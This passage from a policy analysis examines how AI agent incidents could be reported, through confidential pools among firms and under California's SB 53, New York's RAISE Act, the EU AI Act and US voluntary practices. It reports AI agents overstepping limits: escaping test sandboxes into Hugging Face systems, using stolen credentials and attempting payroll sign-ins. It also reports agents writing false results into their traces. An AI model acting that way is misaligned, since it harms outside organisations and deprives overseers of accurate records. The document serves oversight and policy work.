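This kind of fear affects what people write down. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. The survey measured what physicians said they would do, so the real effect may be smaller. The paper also cites research finding that firms may deliberately document less when they expect a lawsuit.

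Joining a pool adds less legal risk for serious incidents than it appears to, because American courts already expect a company to preserve relevant evidence once it anticipates a lawsuit. Destroying traces after a break-in could do the company more harm than keeping them. The added risk is greater for near misses, which are also the incidents a pool most needs reports of. A company has little reason to expect a lawsuit over an email that the mail server blocked, so a written analysis of it creates a record that might otherwise never have existed.

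Members could promise by contract not to use one another's reports in disputes among themselves, but only legislation could bind customers, shareholders or state attorneys general. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 offers a useful model from medicine. Under the act, a hospital can send its analysis of an error to a registered safety organization, and courts generally can't obtain that analysis. This protection doesn't cover the patient's original medical record.

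A law for agents could likewise protect the report and the pool's analysis while leaving the trace available to anyone with a claim. This would answer much of Flores's objection, because the company would gain no immunity for the harm itself. Injured people would lose access to some frank internal opinions but keep the evidence of what the agent did. Companies would have one less reason to stay silent, but the law wouldn't guarantee that they report. Hospitals had this protection by 2018 and still failed to capture about half the harm that researchers found in that year's sample.

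### Competition law

Agreements between rivals attract suspicion under competition law, and company lawyers often prefer silence to a small risk of an investigation. Just Security reports that the law isn't clear enough for in-house lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other AI companies about security, and that small startups may find the legal review even harder to afford. In the last weeks of the Biden administration, American agencies made the law less clear by withdrawing their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), an advocacy group that generally favors less regulation, complained that nothing had replaced them and asked for explicit safe harbors for work on AI safety and security.

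Lawfare suggests that Congress could copy the exemption it created for sharing information about cyber threats. The 2015 law containing that exemption lapsed for several weeks in late 2025 before Congress temporarily renewed it, so companies might hesitate to build a permanent exchange that depends on a similar exemption.

The antitrust risk depends heavily on what members discuss. A report that an agent used a stray password contains nothing about prices, customers or release dates, and in 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. Members would face more risk if they agreed to delay a product or to stop buying from a particular vendor. A neutral coordinator can keep such subjects out of the exchange, and the Frontier Model Forum says it designed its own arrangement to comply with antitrust law.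 Most operators also face less risk than AI developers do, because a manufacturer, a hospital and an airline that run the same model don't compete with one another.

### Trade secrets and customer data

A full trace from the manufacturer's finance agent would expose the agent's standing instructions, the company's suppliers and 212 salaries. A reviewer would be slow to remove every sensitive passage from thousands of lines, and may miss some.

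The pool can avoid most of this by leaving traces where they are. The manufacturer would send a short description of the model version, the task in general terms, the tools and permissions, the refusal, and what the agent did next. If analysts thought the behavior might occur elsewhere, they would send members a search to run on their own records, as in the calculation at the start of this section. Customer data and most trade secrets would stay inside each firm.

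The method requires every member to have searchable logs in roughly compatible formats and someone to check the results. A badly written search might return thousands of harmless sessions. The pool would also have to trust each member's count, but a firm that finds 30 cases may be tempted to report three. For the most serious behavior, an independent investigator could inspect a sample of traces on the member's premises.

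### Who contributes and who benefits

A firm can benefit from a pool without contributing to it, so it can reasonably decide to save itself the effort of reporting. But if many firms do this, they can ruin the pool. If one of the 200 firms stops reporting, the chance of two reports in a month falls from 26.4% to 26.2%, which that firm would never notice. If half of them stop, the chance falls to 9%.

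Large operators have another reason not to pool reports. SiliconANGLE reports that Uber runs its detection system on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day, or about 6 million a month. If all those sessions used one model, and the other assumptions stayed the same, Uber would wait about seven months on average for a second report of the password behavior, compared with 33 years for the smaller firm. Uber would contribute as many reports as 60 of the smaller firms but need the pool much less.

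A minimum number of reports per member would encourage padding. Requiring members to answer search requests would be better, because "we searched 100,000 sessions and found none" is a useful answer that any member can give honestly. The pool could then reserve its tests and detailed findings for members that answer. Reserving them conflicts with Accascina's demand for public lessons, but a company that can read everything for free has less reason to join. As a compromise, the pool could publish a plain warning and the immediate remedy at once, and give contributors the detection rules first.

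Legal duties can also produce reports. Manufacturers file an estimated 90% of the reports in the main American database of medical device problems because the law requires them to, so the database offers little evidence of how much companies would report voluntarily.

### When the vendor learns of a customer's failure

Most firms use a model through an online service and depend on its developer to fix the model itself, so if a pool withheld reports from developers, many causes of unexpected behavior would remain. But a firm has reasons to keep its reports from the developer. A report may show that the firm gave an agent far too much access or broke the terms of service. The developer could use that to reject a claim for damages, or mention the incident to a competitor's sales team.

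The coordinator can tell the vendor that agents on a certain model version have used credentials they found at several firms, without naming the firms. If the vendor needs a trace, the coordinator can ask a firm for one, and the firm may refuse. Rules for vendors could follow the Frontier Model Forum's limits on use. Vendors that receive reports would agree to use them only to investigate and repair the behavior, and never in contract disputes, sales or pricing.

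Vendors may hesitate too, because a shared record of their models' failures would be useful to buyers and to people suing them. Membership would still give them customers' knowledge of what the agent should have done, which they can't easily get alone. With OpenAI, Anthropic and Google outside SAFE, the exchange could warn operators about those companies' models but would have no agreed way to get them fixed.

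### What removing names can protect

Removing the names of employees and customers from a report hides their identities from most readers. It does much less to hide the firm, because a few ordinary facts can rule out most other members. Suppose 80 of the 200 members run a particular model, eight of those 80 are manufacturers, and one of the eight uses the model for month-end accounts. A report that mentions the model, the industry and the task identifies that firm to anyone who knows the membership.

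Analysts can remove some of these details, but they need the model's version to tell who else is at risk. The industry matters less in this case. If one in eight of the 80 firms uses the model for month-end accounts, leaving out the industry would raise the number of possible firms from one to 10. Giving the month instead of the exact date would also make the firm harder to identify. The pool could keep the full report in a restricted file and release the removed details only where an investigation needs them.

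Some readers will recognize the firm even in a de-identified report. An organization that an agent broke into already knows what happened to it. A vendor that stores its customers' sessions may be able to find the matching one, and anybody can compare the report with the news. A court could also order the exchange to hand over the list of names if the exchange still holds it. The exchange could destroy its copy once its questions are answered, as NASA does, but then it could not go back to the firm with more questions if a similar case appeared a year later.

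If the exchange waited until three firms had reported the same behavior before telling members, each firm would be harder to identify. In the example, with one report a month across the pool, the third report would come about two months after the first, which is a long time to leave members unwarned about a dangerous tendency. The exchange could instead warn members of the behavior after the first report and withhold the circumstances until other firms have reported it.

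None of this works for a model that only one member runs, such as one it has retrained on its own records, because naming the model identifies the firm. The exchange should explain this before the firm submits anything, and let the firm choose whether the report goes to every member, to the developer of the original model, or only to the analysts.

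## Reporting laws tested against real incidents

Unlike joining a pool, obeying a reporting law is mandatory. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require some AI companies to report serious incidents, but none of the agent incidents of 2026 clearly triggered any of these laws.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies only to frontier developers, which the law defines by how much computing power they used in training. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

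- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit this behavior don't count.

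Only the deception clause can apply when nobody has been harmed, and even it depends on the law's very high threshold for catastrophic risk.

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report can be very short, with the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. Members of the public can also report incidents. The office has to review developers' reports, but it doesn't have to review the public's.

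New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition and requires the same four items. Developers have 72 hours to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Under New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe it has. The same amendments postponed the law to January 1, 2027. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The penalty clause names only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, although smaller frontier developers also have to report.

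A similar Illinois law, also with a 72-hour limit, takes effect at the start of 2027 (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*).

### The European Union

The AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". Hennis lists the four outcomes that count: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

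Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have to report such incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The code of practice that OpenAI and others signed in 2025 sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the outcome.

A separate set of duties covers high-risk AI systems, whoever made the underlying model. The provider has to report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, within 10 days if someone has died, or within two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. A company that only uses the system must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the national authority. Most operators would come under this last rule, but it isn't in force yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the users' duties to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists.

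### The voluntary channel in Washington

No federal law clearly requires American companies to report agents that break out of their limits. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices that include notifying the government. Hoefer writes that these practices set up channels for reporting both control incidents and near misses to the three agencies.

After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a disclosure process. The process is meant to cover breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, as well as agents that cross limits by themselves. Until officials publish it, companies can't know which events they would have to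 report or what would happen if they didn't.

### Three events under four sets of rules

The table applies the rules to the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's 20 visa applications, and an invented near miss. In the invented case, the manufacturer's finance agent tries to sign in to the payroll system with J. Osei's password, and the system blocks the attempt. "Official" marks a responsible authority's statement on whether the event was reportable, and "Reading" marks an interpretation of the rule's text.

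| Event | California | New York, if already in force | EU | Voluntary US practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Official: below the threshold | Reading: below the threshold, because the definition is the same | Reading: unclear; OpenAI notified the AI Office | Reading: control incident |
| Visa applications | Reading: below the threshold; no injury or known deception of the developer | Reading: below the threshold | Reading: below the threshold; no serious harm | Reading: control incident |
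| Blocked payroll sign-in | Reading: not covered; the manufacturer is not a frontier developer | Reading: not covered | Reading: not covered; no serious harm | Reading: near miss, if the practices apply to this agent |

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The office later said SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

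The law's exclusion for certain safety tests probably does not cover the one OpenAI was running, although KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* uses that exclusion to explain the result. The exclusion appears only in the deception clause and covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, whereas ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. Snow also spoke 16 days before METR reported that some of the agents had put false results in their traces, which is arguably deception aimed at the developer's controls. Whether the event met the law's threshold is therefore a closer question than the public discussion suggests. The state could still reasonably conclude that it did not, since the deceptions investigators found were small and the law requires a materially increased catastrophic risk.

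It is also unclear whether SB 53 covered the model in the visa applications case, because LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026.

In Europe, OpenAI did notify the authorities about the Hugging Face break-in. Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. This doesn't establish that OpenAI had to report. The break-in killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure, so it may not fit any of the four outcomes. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they aren't binding. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

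Other laws may apply to the manufacturer. If the agent had got into payroll and exposed 212 salaries, data-protection law might have required the company to notify the employees, just as it might if a person had exposed them.

### Why the threshold matters more than the deadline

On June 27, OpenAI's responders found agents using the package store as a route through the company's network. If these laws had required a report whenever agents got around limits on their network access, even without an injury, OpenAI would have had to report this. A 72-hour deadline counted from that day would have fallen on June 30, 11 days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 12, the day after they entered.

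A report to a state office would not have stopped the tests by itself, but someone at OpenAI would have had to write down what the agents were doing and explain it to people with no stake in the test schedule.

A 72-hour reporting rule would have produced earlier warnings in two other cases, if it had covered them. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then sent an email to a general public inbox. OpenAI has apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Hoefer writes that Anthropic detected the false homicide tip in late September, so at least a week passed before it told the Philadelphia police on October 7.

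Lawmakers are already considering lower reporting thresholds. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, would count any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is injured. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered new safety plans in September and published recommendations on November 18. They include wider incident reporting, independent testing during training as well as after release, and state power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). None of these proposals is law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI, which opposed the stricter bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, has also asked California to toughen SB 53.

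*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, gives the best argument for a lower threshold. It describes the law as a way to collect evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. If the worst known break-in of the summer falls below the threshold, the state's incident reports will add very little to that evidence.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

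GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 18, 2026) argues that the public learned of the recent incidents from companies, victims, independent researchers and government testers, even though several places already had reporting laws. It makes seven recommendations. The right-hand column is an inference about which of the year's problems each one addresses.

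| GovAI's recommendation | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI's early sightings of the message board harmed no outsider |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The Hugging Face break-in and the visa applications both began in tests |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events | METR's investigators had six days, on terms OpenAI set |
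| Make it easier to trace an agent to its operator | Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken in |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Anthropic had no log of the employee's agents that deleted other jobs |
| Test safe harbors for early, candid reports | Companies fear that reports will help people sue them |
| Require repair plans, check them and share the lessons | OpenAI resumed its tests on July 7 without understanding the agents' behavior |

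The seventh recommendation would fill a gap in all these laws. California and New York can pass reports to other parts of government, but neither law requires the state to warn other developers or operators. GovAI notes that the EU's rules don't require developers to share lessons routinely either.

Reliable tracing could have saved days in July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence. It may be the hardest recommendation to carry out, because an agent that uses stolen credentials looks like the credentials' owner. An operator could label its agents' ordinary traffic but couldn't rely on an agent to keep the label while working around a restriction.

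GovAI's proposals concern frontier developers. They would do little for the manufacturer unless its vendor had to report problems that customers found.

### Who else should report

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argues for combining three kinds of reporting. Organizations would have to report certain incidents. They and their staff could report others voluntarily, and members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups would have an easy way to report what they saw. A single authority would set minimum requirements and a standard classification, which agencies could adapt to their own fields. An independent board would investigate the most significant incidents.

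CSET bases its case for several reporting routes on other industries. Voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare, while transportation had investigators who turned incidents into safety recommendations. CSET was writing before SB 53 and could find no significant American legislation on AI incident reporting. The events of 2026 support having several routes. Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI recognized its own part in it, and the UK AI Security Institute reported a case that Anthropic had not found. Under SB 53, however, members of the public can report only critical safety incidents, so the manufacturer's clerk cannot use the state's form.

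Matias and Zhang (2026) go further in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a response to the RAISE Act from the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University. They object to defining risk by how much computing power a developer used, because a modest model can do serious damage if it has powerful tools and little supervision. They would instead look at how independently an agent works, where people use it and which tools it has.

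A reporting law that relies on the model's developer may miss incidents involving open models, because the developer usually can't see what an agent does when a company runs it on a downloaded model. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to cover the whole supply chain, from the developer to the company that runs the agent.

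This would cover the operators who see most everyday failures. But it could also cover millions of people who run a simple agent at work, so lawmakers would need a threshold based on what an agent can access. An agent that can move money or delete live data might qualify, while one that drafts meeting notes would not. Nobody has yet tested where to set that threshold.

### Cost, floods and defensive reporting

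A state report with four short entries costs little to write. Keeping traces, working out what happened and paying lawyers to decide whether an event qualifies cost more. New York will also charge large developers to fund its office. OpenAI can afford all this, but a small company that runs one agent may not be able to.

Whether a reporting law produces too many reports depends on which incidents it covers. The governor's office counts "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited outside systems. Even a small office could read a report on each of these. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, argues that the bill would require a report within 72 hours of any escape from a sandbox, and that no networked environment is completely secure. Such a requirement could produce many more reports, though still from a handful of companies.

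If 10,000 ordinary firms each reported five near misses a month, the authority would receive 50,000 reports. Spending 10 minutes on each would take about 8,300 hours a month, the work of some 52 full-time reviewers, before any investigation began. This is a good reason to keep most near-miss reports inside firms and confidential pools, and to require them only from developers.

Penalties can also lead companies to report defensively. Suppose a report costs a company $5,000 in staff and legal time, and failing to file could bring New York's $1 million penalty. Filing is cheaper whenever the chance of a penalty is above 0.5%. A cautious lawyer would report almost anything near the reporting threshold, in wording that reveals as little as possible.

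The same lawyer may have reasons to keep quiet because, as Hoefer points out, a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor. New York's 72-hour deadline can start running once a company knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, which may discourage staff from writing down early suspicions. Matias and Zhang also think the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. They suggest reducing the burden of filing reports and setting strong conflict-of-interest rules.

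These objections have hardly been tested because so few events have qualified. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

### What the public will see

Both states exempt incident reports from public records requests. California can share them with legislators and the governor, but these copies may have trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). The public will instead get an annual summary that combines the incidents and leaves out names. California's first summary is due on January 1, 2027, and New York's is due a year later.

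Some secrecy is justified, since a report may describe an unfixed flaw. But because only a few developers are covered, the summary may have to be very vague to protect their identities. There may also be almost nothing to summarize. If no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold, as Fischer and Presta conclude, a short first summary would reflect the definition more than how agents behaved in 2026.

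### What an internal system needs to record

The clerk's report on the payroll sign-in included the time, the model version, the agent's permissions and a link to the trace. An organization would need a few more entries to tell whether it had a legal duty to report the incident, and to do so in time.

| Entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| When the event happened, when someone first noticed it, and when someone understood it | The legal deadlines start at different points |
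| Any death, injury, damage, disruption of infrastructure or breach of rights | These outcomes decide whether most of the rules apply |
| Whether the agent deceived anyone, and what any test was designed to elicit | The deception clause in California and New York depends on both |
| Whether the agent was in training, testing, internal use or customer use | Both states ask about internal use |
| The country where the event occurred, and whether the use is high-risk | These determine which European authority and duties apply |
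| Contacts at the model's developer and the system's provider | European users will have to tell the provider first |
| Who decided whether to notify an authority, when and why | The company may have to defend the decision later |

The reporting team should fill these in after the first review, so the clerk doesn't have to learn the law. The team should keep the original times even if it later changes its mind about the cause. Anthropic took six weeks to decide that its agents' break-ins were misaligned, and a record of only the final judgment would not show when the company first had the facts.

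The federal practices are more demanding and include logs that agents can't tamper with, a reconstruction of what the agent did, an analysis of the causes and a written review afterward. A firm that already investigates its serious cases will have most of these.

For now, the manufacturer has almost no duty to report agent behavior to a regulator. It should still tell its vendor promptly about anything serious. If the vendor is a frontier developer, a customer's report could give it the facts that start New York's 72-hour reporting period.
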